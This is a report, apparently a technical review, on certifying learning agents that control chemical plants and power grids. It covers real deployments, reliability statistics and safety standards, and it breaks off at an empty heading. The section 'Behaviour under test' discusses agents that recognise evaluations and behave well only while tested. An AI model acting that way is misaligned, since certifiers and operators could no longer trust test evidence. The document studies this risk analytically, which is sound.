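# Certification and Enforcement for Learning Agents That Control Critical Infrastructure

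## Learning software that acts on infrastructure

A learning agent is software that chooses actions using a policy learned from data. The policy may change after deployment. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm the public. Agents trained in simulation now control part of the process at a chemical plant in Japan and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Grid operators in Europe and China use related software, though mostly to advise control room staff.

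Certification is a formal finding, by a third party or an authority, that a system meets stated requirements. It suits equipment that doesn't change between testing and use, such as a relay or a pressure valve. An agent or the plant around it can change after testing, and the evidence behind the certificate then applies to less and less of the running system. Regulators can recover part of that assurance by requiring access to operating data, control over changes to the model, and automatic limits on what the agent may do. How much these requirements achieve depends on where the agent is in the control system and on what can change its behaviour.

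### Operational technology and its layers

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes. Engineers usually draw it as a stack called the Purdue Model, with machinery at the bottom and the company's office network at the top. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance written with eight partner agencies, the US cybersecurity agency CISA arranges the uses of AI by their level in this model.

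| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or to spot deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Distributed control systems, SCADA (remote monitoring and switching), operators' screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
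| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary company IT | Planning work, analysing exported data, language models |

Commands travel down this stack and measurements travel up. An agent on the business network that receives only exported data can only advise, because it has no way to send commands. An agent lower down may have a way, and whether it advises or acts then depends on whether it is allowed to write settings into the control system itself or a person has to enter them. CISA's examples at Levels 2 and 3 are limited to warnings and recommendations, but some plants have already gone further.

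### Reinforcement learning

Many learning agents that control infrastructure use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. At each step the agent reads the state, a set of measurements such as the current on every line. It then picks an action, such as opening a switch, and receives a reward, a number that the designers compute from the result. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected sum of future rewards as large as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less: G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ lies between 0 and 1. (At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 39% as much as an immediate one of the same size.) Anything the designers leave out of the reward has no effect on training, which is why Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute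 of Science and Technology, in a statement for Yokogawa (2023), called the design of the reward function the key to the method. After training, developers can install the policy as a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed until someone installs a new version.

### Six ways an agent's behaviour can change after approval

Online learning causes the most trouble for an authority that has approved an agent, because the agent's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its policy, change during operation. No release step separates one version from the next, so nobody can test a new version before it acts.

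With periodic retraining, each new version of the agent still goes through a release step. The developer trains new parameters on fresh data and installs them, every week or every year, and the model stays frozen in between. Power companies have a practical reason to want regular retraining. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, warns that staff must keep tuning models because the grid changes, sometimes very fast.

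Agents built on language models can change even when their parameters stay fixed, because they work partly from stored memory or context. *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026) reports that a research team at South China University of Technology has proposed a grid agent of this kind. The agent would consult a library of operating manuals, equipment status, past dispatch records, control system logs and emergency plans, so a revised manual or a new log entry could alter its next recommendation.

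The same proposal shows how an agent's tools and permissions might grow without any change to the model. The plan would begin with single-purpose assistants for jobs such as forecasting and fault analysis. It would then spread them across the desks that handle load, generation, security and markets, and end with a hierarchy of agents that carry out dispatch from end to end under human supervision. The same model could draft switching orders in the first year and send them in the fifth.

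A silent update is a change that a vendor makes without telling the operator. It is easiest when the vendor hosts the model on its own servers, because the model can change while the product name and interface stay the same. The update may technically be an ordinary retraining, but the operator, who is responsible for the plant, does not know there is anything to check.

The plant can also change while the agent stays the same. If engineers replace a heat exchanger or a large new customer connects to the grid, the model can receive data unlike anything in its training set. CISA lists this as model drift and counts reduced safety and availability among its effects. The usual way to verify software is to compare the installed file with the approved one, which would detect a retrained model but not a new manual, a wider permission or a new heat exchanger.

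### Agents that control process plants

The longest record comes from an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where one distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers had never managed this column well, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a simulator of the column. For six months the agent only recommended settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system. Then the company let the agent write the settings itself. From January 17 to February 21, 2022, it ran the two valves for 840 hours with no manual takeover and no off-specification product, as a manager at ENEOS Materials recounts in Control Global's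 *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Steam use over the following year was about 40% lower than under manual control, and the agent has now been in service for more than four years. Yokogawa sponsored that article, and nearly everything public about the project comes from the two companies, so these figures lack an independent check.

Operators can stop the agent and go back to ordinary control. Rule-based limits restrict what it may do, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic cut-offs) stay active throughout. At first, operators were hesitant to stop it. According to staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, several operators phoned a colleague during the 35-day run to ask whether it was all right to stop the agent, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators who feel they need permission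 will stop the agent later than assumed in the safety case.

The model at Yokkaichi almost certainly does not learn in service, although neither company says so directly. Staff there describe building a new model and going straight back to the current one if the new one fails, which makes sense only if the model in service does not change. A diagram of Yokogawa's general method in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) also suggests this. It shows two years of plant history going into a simulator, training taking place there, and the finished model going to a control station at the site.

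Yokogawa's 2023 announcement listed as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after engineers had modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Its later account of the project said that a new version, with higher stability, began operation in April 2022 after such a shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model would still have worked and the engineers replaced it anyway. But then the 35-day test used one version and most of the year-long record comes from another, so an authority that wanted to rely on either would have to establish which version it was certifying.

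The second deployment is larger and less well documented. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several coordinated agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, the stage at which an amine solvent strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas. The engineers trained the agents on a simulator, extended their control in three phases, and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. First results, still under evaluation at the time, were a 10% to 15% cut in amine and steam use, about 5% less power, and far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa did not state in the announcement whether the agents learn in service or who can overrule them. It defined "autonomous control AI" as AI robust enough to handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not met before, but gave no figure for that extent,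 which a certifier would need to know.

ENEOS chose a narrow task, which probably explains much of its success. The agent moves two valves to keep a level within 5% of target, and the old controls remain available as a backup. Google's earlier agent for cooling data centres also had a conventional control system to fall back on. A power grid offers far more possible actions, and an error in one place can spread.

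### Agents on power grids

Grid control rooms already use automation. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists automatic generation control, a program that dispatches power stations to hold the system frequency, among their critical tools. According to the paper, operators will accept a new tool only if staff can take manual control when it malfunctions. Researchers hope that learning agents can take on topology control, which means rerouting power by switching lines and regrouping the connections inside substations. Topology control costs little compared with paying generators to change their output, but there are too many combinations for existing methods to search in full.

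In 2019 researchers at RTE, the French transmission operator, and their academic partners created a contest called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes the first round. Entrants' agents ran a simulated grid of 14 substations and 20 lines in five-minute steps over several days. Switching lines on and off gives 2²⁰, or about a million, configurations, and regrouping inside substations adds more. Protection equipment disconnected a line if an overload lasted two steps, and an agent had to wait three steps before reusing a switch.

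The designers gave the most credit for relieving lines close to their limits. For each line, they computed the spare margin m = max(0, 1 − i/i_max), where i is the current and i_max is the most the line can carry without overheating, and they summed 1 − (1 − m)² over all lines. Reducing a line's current from 100% to 90% of its limit adds 0.19 to the score, while reducing it from 10% to zero adds 0.01. A cascading failure ended the run and cancelled its whole score.

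A hundred participants signed up for the contest. The best seven all beat the simple baselines, and the reinforcement-learning entries did best. The test was easy, though. The organisers left out equipment faults and maintenance, because on so small a grid these would often have made the problem unsolvable, and they drew their scenarios only from winter months. An agent that did nothing was already safe most of the time. Success in the contest is evidence that such agents can find useful switching moves, but it is little evidence of how they behave when equipment such as a transformer fails.

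Most grid operators have kept comparable tools advisory. Britain's system operator, NESO, found that 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had software for optimising grid topology partly developed and operational for control room support, and judged the technology to be early-stage. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a program at the Dutch-German company TenneT that recommends switching actions to operators a day ahead. 张, 张 and 张 (2026) report in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* that Hangzhou has what the local press calls an AI dispatcher, which drafts a plan within seconds when a substation nears its limit. Human dispatchers then issue the orders.

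Switzerland has gone a step further, though its software balances the grid and does not switch lines. The transmission operator Swissgrid must constantly correct small gaps between generation and consumption by activating reserve power, which it calls control energy. Its Optimizer began as an advisory tool that control room staff distrusted and hardly used, so the company brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, according to Swissgrid (2026), it became an autopilot that selects and activates control energy without waiting for approval. Operators regularly check the results afterwards. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes continuing improvements to the product but does not mention reinforcement learning, learning in service, or a procedure for overruling the software.

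The closest real-grid counterpart to a contest agent acting unaided is a pilot in Xinchang County, in Zhejiang Province, China. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, as solar output surged and power began to flow backwards through the local network, a reinforcement-learning agent issued commands to halt hydropower units and changed the operating mode of two 35 kV and three 10 kV lines. This is a single short account from state media, and it leaves open whether a dispatcher confirmed the commands, whether anyone could have blocked them, and whether the agent continues to learn. People still give the orders on Hangzhou's grid, which belongs to the same provincial company, so the word "automatically" in the Xinchang report may not mean that the agent acted without human approval.

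Reports from elsewhere in China are worded even more loosely. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) credits an AI platform with handling dispatch at a 10-gigawatt hydro, wind and solar base in Sichuan, but the gains it reports are in forecasting and planning. Inflow analysis and operation planning now take about 10 minutes instead of one to two hours, and the accuracy of inflow forecasts has risen by around 5%. *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单* (徐 and 张, 2026) reports that China's National Energy Administration has put 93 AI projects on a pilot list, including a more ambitious plan for a very large city's dispatch hub that would cover perception, decision and control. On the public evidence, a reinforcement-learning agent may already act alone on a county-level distribution grid, but no transmission operator is known to let one switch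 lines.

### An invented agent for a regional grid

In this hypothetical example, which is somewhat ahead of known practice, a regional grid company uses a learning agent to relieve overloaded lines. Every five minutes, the agent reads the current on each line, the position of each switch, the charge in the company's batteries and the forecast for the next few hours. It may then open or close a line, charge or discharge a battery, or do nothing. Its reward falls when a line exceeds its limit, and falls by a smaller amount when the agent switches something or wears down a battery. The agent is allowed to send these commands through the SCADA system without waiting for human approval, and the control room can switch it off.

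Each Sunday night the developer adds the week's records to the training data, trains a new version in a simulator and installs it. The agent's model then stays fixed for the week and makes 2,016 decisions before the next version replaces it. The company runs 52 versions a year.

Suppose the company has the agent certified in January, and a large data centre connects to the grid on a Tuesday in August. For the rest of that week, the frozen model has to handle power flows absent from its training data. On Sunday the developer retrains it, and the new version handles the data centre well. But the retraining also slightly changes how the agent responds to a cold, windless evening. The company won't encounter those conditions again until December, about sixteen versions later, and the certifier will have tested none of those versions.

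## What a certificate claims and why further learning weakens it

A short argument leads to the conclusion that the grid agent's January certificate no longer covers the version in service in December:

1. A certificate rests on evidence about one version of a system in one operating domain, the range of conditions in which somebody gathered that evidence.
2. Evidence about one version supports claims about another version only if the two are alike in the ways that matter for safety.
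3. Further learning can change an agent's behaviour by an amount that nobody has bounded.
4. So the certificate does not cover the later version.

The December model could easily be safer than the January one, since its training data include the data centre, but the January tests provide little evidence of whether it is.

### One version in one set of conditions

Few engineers would dispute that safety evidence applies only to the version and conditions it came from. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) points out that IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that a program's reliability always means its reliability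 in some environment, and that they knew of no way to test it in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

A certificate can also rest on how the developer works. This evidence carries over more easily from one version to the next, because the same team uses the same method every week. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a method has produced n good products in n attempts, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that the next product is good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a grid company that has produced 52 good versions, this is 53/54, or about 98%. At 52 versions a year, the company should expect roughly one bad version in the following year. Even this estimate requires knowing that all 52 versions were good, which a week of service for each can't show.

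### What a record without failures can show

Suppose an agent fails at a steady average rate of λ per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability of seeing no failure in T hours is then e^(−λT). If λ were 3/T, that probability would be e^(−3), or about 5%. An assessor who has watched the agent for T hours without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below p per hour takes about 3/p hours without a failure.

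A rate of 0.00001 per hour is a modest target for software that can black out a region, since it is the upper limit of the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508 for equipment in continuous use. Demonstrating it would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, but each version of the grid agent lasts only a week.

| Record of one version, with no failures | Hours | Rate it supports, at 95% confidence | In other words, less than one failure per |
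|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, one week | 168 | Below about 0.018 per hour | 56 hours |
| A run as long as the 35-day test at Yokkaichi | 840 | Below about 0.0036 per hour | 12 days |
| A model frozen for a year | 8,760 | Below about 0.00034 per hour | 4 months |
| A model frozen for 34 years | 300,000 | Below about 0.00001 per hour | 11 years |

The limits of this kind of testing have been known since the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer fails on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000.

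Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different route. An assessor who knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failure should put its chance of lasting another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After one week without failure, the grid agent has an even chance of getting through a second week and about a 2% chance of getting through the next 52. Real assessors know more than this, but they must rely heavily on that other knowledge to predict reliability far beyond the length of the test. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours, an assessor must more or less have believed it before the test began.

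A relay manufacturer can add together the hours of thousands of identical units, but a regional grid company has only one grid and one agent. The agent's 2,016 decisions in a week don't count as 2,016 separate tests, because the decisions it makes on one hot afternoon are all much alike. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, doubts that assessors can ever be certain that an assumption like independence holds in practice. Online learning can also change the agent's probability of failure over time. Butler and Finelli note that such variation requires even more testing, because the assessor has a different rate to estimate at each moment.

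### Whether a new version can inherit the old record

Restarting the operating record from zero every Sunday seems wasteful, and Salako and colleagues consider that objection reasonable. They write that a small change can radically reduce reliability but rarely does. The old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so, and it is hard to say how much less. Littlewood and Strigini wanted a convincing measure of similarity between two pieces of software and concluded that none existed. For two versions of a neural network, a developer can at least count how often both choose the same action on a set of recorded cases. That count is useful, but it can't reveal a difference on a cold, windless evening if the recorded cases don't include one.

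Conservative Bayesian inference is the most careful attempt to quantify how much evidence the old record provides. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible level of reliability, and updates it as test results arrive. Few assessors can justify a full prior. With the conservative method, they instead state one or two beliefs they can defend, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, and report the most pessimistic result.

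Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give a simple case. The assessor knows that the old version fails on a fraction q of the occasions when it has to act, and is confident to degree c that the new version is no worse. With probability c, then, the new version fails at most as often as the old one. With probability 1 − c it is worse, and nothing rules out that it fails every time. The worst-case expected probability of failure is therefore

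c·q + (1 − c)·1 = 1 − (1 − q)·c.

Suppose the old agent fails on one decision in 100,000 and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is at least as reliable. If the assessor must allow for the new agent failing on every decision when that judgment is wrong, the failure rate the assessor can defend is about one in 100. This is a thousand times higher than the old agent's rate, and it comes almost entirely from the 1% doubt, so the old agent's record has almost no influence on it.

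This is the position before anyone tests the new version. A few tests soon rule out an agent that fails every time. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how confident an assessor can be with both an old record and some new tests. In their example, a self-driving car has driven in a city through winter and must now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car's chance of failure per traffic scenario is below 0.0001 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer figure is below 0.001. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

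The car's software stays the same throughout this example, and the method does not yet cover software and conditions changing together. The 90% reflects a drop in the share of dangerous scenarios from 14% in winter to 9% in summer, which anyone can check against weather and traffic records. A retrained agent lacks such a source. For last Sunday's version of the grid agent, the nearest equivalent is how often earlier retraining made the agent worse, which the company may never have found out.

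An assessor can't treat the old version's record as the new version's, even if the new version is certain to be better. Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's reliability distribution as the prior for the new system gives overly optimistic answers. For example, suppose the old version had a fault that caused a failure once in ten decisions, and the new version may have one that causes a failure once in a hundred. A hundred tests would almost certainly expose the old fault but have roughly a one in three chance of missing the new one, so passing them is weaker evidence about the new version than about the old.

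Aviation builds confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series has made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might number about 1,000. At the start, regulators need only enough evidence to cover perhaps the first six months and the few aircraft then in service, rather than the whole life of the aircraft type. Those six months then become evidence for the next six. This works because the aircraft type stays the same from one period to the next. If the grid company copied the scheme with weekly stages, each stage would begin with a different model.

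Besides a system's record, developers can cite its improvement from version to version. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend for a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six bugs. They estimated that reaching the flight computer's target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. That target is extreme, but a trend is also weaker evidence for the grid agent. Each change to Butler and Finelli's program fixed a known bug, while routine retraining doesn't fix a specific fault, so there is less reason to expect each version to be better than the last.

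### How far learning can move a policy

Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the possible harm from a bad fix to safety-critical software has no upper limit. They saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Programmers who change ordinary software at least know which lines they have changed, but retraining a neural network adjusts many parameters at once, and each can affect the agent's response to many situations.

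The best-known failure in further learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new data. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a key risk in software that the US Navy wants to keep training after deployment. The hypothetical grid agent's changed response to a cold, windless evening is a mild example.

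Allowing only small adjustments to the parameters limits the change in behavior less than a developer might hope, because the agent chooses between separate actions. If opening line 7 scores 0.501 and opening line 12 scores 0.499, a tiny adjustment can reverse the choice, and the two actions can send power along different routes. Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry and infer that it will hold a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers usually can't make this kind of inference about software, because its failures come from particular combinations of inputs and not from too much of some measurable stress.

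The claim that nobody has bounded the effects of learning is sound for the policy but weaker for what happens on the grid, because a separate mechanism that blocks dangerous commands can limit the damage a bad policy does. This holds however much learning has changed the policy, provided the mechanism doesn't learn and has accurate information about the grid.

### Simulated hours

A simulator can run much faster than a real grid, especially when the agent makes only one decision every five minutes. At that pace, a failure rate of 0.00001 per hour is about one failure in 1.2 million decisions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the company needs about 3.6 million simulated decisions without a failure, equivalent to 34 years of operation. If the simulator needs a tenth of a second for each decision, the test takes 100 hours on one computer, or about four days,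 so the company could test every weekly version this way before installing it.

Butler and Finelli recognized this possibility but thought it of little use for the systems they were considering. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a simulator can't run it much faster than real time. They also warned that slower systems tend to need more computing time per input, and that somebody has to determine whether each answer was right. If each decision took ten seconds to compute, the grid company would need about 60 computers to finish within a week, which it could still afford. By this arithmetic alone, simulation can make up for the shortage of test hours.

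Simulated hours count as evidence only if the simulator resembles the grid in the ways that matter. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that grid applications rely overwhelmingly on simulated environments because training on a real grid is too dangerous, and they warn that errors in the simulated dynamics can lead to unsafe actions. The grid company's developer also trains the agent in a simulator. If the certifier uses the same one, its tests won't expose an agent that has come to depend on a mistake in the simulator. The 34 simulated years also need 34 years' worth of varied weather, demand and equipment faults, because replaying last year's records 34 times adds hours but very little evidence.

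### Mathematical proof

Formal verification replaces testing with a proof that the software meets a specification for every input in some range. For a grid agent, the proof might establish that the policy never opens a line when that would overload a neighbouring line. Such a proof avoids the 3/p rule. A computer can also repeat an automated proof for each new version, so weekly retraining is less of an obstacle.

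Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof may contain an error, and that even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, not to the actual product in the world. Better tools have reduced the first problem since 1993, but they can't remove the second. A proof about the grid agent has to include a description of the grid, and that description is wrong on the Tuesday when the data centre connects. Su and colleagues make a related point about learning methods with theoretical guarantees. An agent that satisfies its safety constraints in theory may still violate them in service because the model differs from the real system.

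Proof is therefore most useful for properties that depend little on the agent's surroundings. The new data centre could invalidate a proof that the agent never causes an overload, but it will not affect a proof that the agent never sends more than one switching command every 15 minutes.

### Forbidding the agent to learn

If learning undermines the certificate, a regulator could forbid it. The company would install the January model and not update it. One advantage is that the model can't forget anything. Another is that all its hours of service count towards the same record, so after a year without failure the company could claim a failure rate below 0.00034 per hour.

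But the certificate depended on the conditions as well as the version, and the regulator can't stop the grid from changing. Goodman and colleagues show in a small experiment how a fixed model can fail when conditions change. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits turned by up to 10 degrees. It identified every digit correctly when they turned the images by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of them at 90 to 120 degrees. A digit classifier is very different from a power grid, but the pattern is worrying for a certifier because good results just outside the training conditions didn't indicate how bad the results would be further out.

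Retraining only partly solves the problem. In the same study, an automatic retraining system kept the classifier usable well beyond its original range when the images changed slowly, but made little difference when they changed fast. A grid changes at both speeds. Demand drifts over years, while a large customer or a new power line arrives in a day. Until the next release, a retrained agent has had no more training on that sudden change than a frozen one. Accuracy in service is also impossible to measure directly, because nobody labels the live images. Goodman and colleagues had to use the classifier's own confidence, and the similarity of new images to old ones, as substitutes.

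A ban on learning makes sense where the process is stable and engineers know when they have altered it. The distillation column at Yokkaichi probably meets both conditions, since major modifications happen during maintenance shutdowns. On a regional grid, customers and generators make many of the changes, so a ban keeps the model identical to the certified version, but the evidence for its certificate goes out of date as the grid changes.

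### When the agent's actions shape its own data

A grid agent changes the grid, and its next version learns from records of the changed grid. Suppose the agent opens line 12 whenever demand is high. After a few months, the company has hundreds of records of high demand with line 12 open and hardly any with it closed. If opening the line was a mistake, the next version has little data that could correct it.

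The certifier has the same difficulty when counting failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and it has removed the evidence that would show which. Analysts can reconstruct what would probably have happened without the braking, but the answer depends on the model they use.

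They also show that vague records do more damage than one would expect. In their calculations, when it was recorded only that the monitor had failed, and not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake in time, even cautious assumptions could lead an assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They study the monitoring of cars, not the retraining of grid agents, but the grid company would face the same choice over whether to log a needless switching action separately from a missed overload.

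Training in a simulator weakens the loop, because the developer can make the agent try the busy afternoon with line 12 closed. It doesn't remove the loop entirely, since the company takes its scenarios from its own records and can correct the simulator only from situations that the agent allowed to happen.

### Behaviour under test

All of these methods assume that the agent acts in a test as it would in service. This assumption is uncontroversial for a relay, but *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Cohen and colleagues, argues that it fails for a sufficiently capable agent that plans over long periods. If such an agent could tell that it was being tested, and good behaviour in the test helped it to pursue its goal later, it might behave well only until the test ended. A test realistic enough to prevent this might have to give the agent a real opportunity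 to do harm.

Part of this argument now has experimental support. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading language models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that such recognition had become more common. To cheat on a test, however, an agent also needs an aim that cheating would serve, and the ability to recognise a test is not evidence of such an aim.

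For the grid agents that exist today, this is mostly a concern for the future. An agent trained to relieve overloads reads currents and switch positions, and has no information about certifiers. It may still behave differently in a simulator because simulated measurements are cleaner than real ones. The concern is greater for agents built on language models, such as the one proposed at South China University of Technology, because they would read manuals and logs that could contain signs of a test. Letting an agent advise on the live system before it acts, as ENEOS did for six months, gives it real measurements. Even then, the agent could distinguish a period when people filter its recommendations from one when its commands take effect.

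### Measuring the robustness of grid agents

Researchers who work on grid agents usually study how much a disturbance worsens an agent's performance, which is a narrower question than whether the agent is safe. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) defines robustness as the ability to keep performing under a disturbance and resilience as the ability to recover from one.

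They measure robustness by running the same agent with and without the disturbance. They compare the total reward, the number of steps before the grid fails, and the reward per action, which falls if the agent starts switching things needlessly. They also count how many decisions change and measure how closely each new decision resembles the original. For resilience, they measure how long performance takes to reach its lowest point, how long it takes to recover, and how much reward the agent loses on the way.

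They applied these measures to an existing agent on a simulated grid of 14 substations and averaged the results over 35 runs of up to 28 days each. The disturbances altered the measurements the agent received but not the grid itself.

| Disturbance to the measurements | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Performance compared with an undisturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors and gaps, with a 20% chance of a new one at each step | 6.1 | Ran for about 95% as many steps before the grid failed |
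| Random errors and gaps, with a new one at every step | 33.7 | Fell below the 90% that the agent mostly kept under milder random errors |
| Alterations of up to 10%, calculated at every step to make the agent's best action look worse | 1.7 | Reward and number of steps both above 90% |
| Attacks by a second learning agent, which chose when and how to interfere | 53.4 | Reward, number of steps and reward per action all below 30% |

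An agent that coped well with faulty sensors and with one kind of deliberate attack failed under another. Under the learned attacks, the state of the grid also took an average of 1,057 steps (more than three and a half days of grid time) to get from its lowest point to its best recovery, compared with about 300 steps under random errors. An operator would learn almost nothing from a certificate that described this agent as "robust" without naming the disturbance.

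These measures suit a model that changes often, because a computer can repeat them for every version, and they could form part of the tests for accepting an update. Their main limitation is that they only cover false measurements. In the data centre example, the measurements are accurate but the grid is new, and Tjhay and colleagues did not test that situation. They also leave it to future work with grid operators to decide what scores an agent would need before anyone could certify it as safe to operate.

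## How existing safety standards treat software that learns

Safety authorities have mostly avoided certifying learning agents and have certified something closely related instead. In process plants, certificates cover the equipment that shuts the process down when control fails. Aviation authorities approve fixed versions of an aircraft's software, nuclear regulators assess a whole plant, and certificates on the North American grid are issued to people.

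### Industrial plant

Standards for process plants, cars, railways and nuclear power all build on IEC 61508, first published in 1998. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, distinguishes a plant's ordinary control system, which keeps the process running as intended, from its safety system, which acts when ordinary control has failed. The safety system performs safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers give each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it has to remove.

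| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously | Shortest average time between dangerous failures at that hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
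| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

Demonstrating even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, would take 34 years of failure-free testing, so the level also determines how engineers must design and check the system. An independent company, such as one of the German TÜV firms, then issues the certificate. For example, TÜV SÜD certified ABB's AC 800M controller. Engineers who program its safety functions in a text language may not use loops, and the programming tool will not load a program that breaks certain rules.

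Engineers assess whether each change to a system could compromise safety. For example, replacing a sensor with one that has a different measuring range can mean revising the hazard analysis. Online learning changes a model's parameters without this assessment.

The current edition of the standard, from 2010, advises against AI in safety functions. Its list of techniques for software architecture includes dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running, and the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. The advice on dynamic reconfiguration is the same. A developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended" by justifying it and getting the assessor to agree.

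Lundteigen nevertheless writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, and in practice she is probably right. An assessor checks software against its specification, but a trained model's specification is only implicit in its training data. Nobody can review the model's parameters the way they would review ordinary code. A safety function must also behave the same way every time, because unexpected behavior during an emergency can make it worse.

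Engineers raised some of these objections to programmable controllers in the 1980s. They understood relays, and they worried that software could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. IEC 61508 came out of the effort to address those worries, so the exclusion of AI may also be temporary. But engineers accepted programmable controllers partly because they agreed on how to write and check the programs, and nobody writes the parameters that determine a neural network's behaviour.

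A third edition of IEC 61508 is in preparation. National committees could vote until May 2025 on the draft of its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), with publication planned for September 2026. The consultancy Gofore, in *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), expected the main parts in 2027 and reported that the new edition would make some provision for non-deterministic algorithms, without much detail.

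None of this applies directly to the agent at Yokkaichi, which belongs to the ordinary control system. An IEC 61508 certificate would cover the interlocks around it. The agent can still affect how much protection those interlocks give, because engineers estimate the accident rate by multiplying how often a safety function is needed by the chance that it fails. If a plant needs a function once every two years and the function fails one time in 200, an accident happens about once in 400 years. If a retrained agent then runs the process closer to its limits, so that the plant needs the function twice a year, the estimate becomes one accident in 100 years, even though the certified equipment hasn't changed.

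### Guidance written for AI

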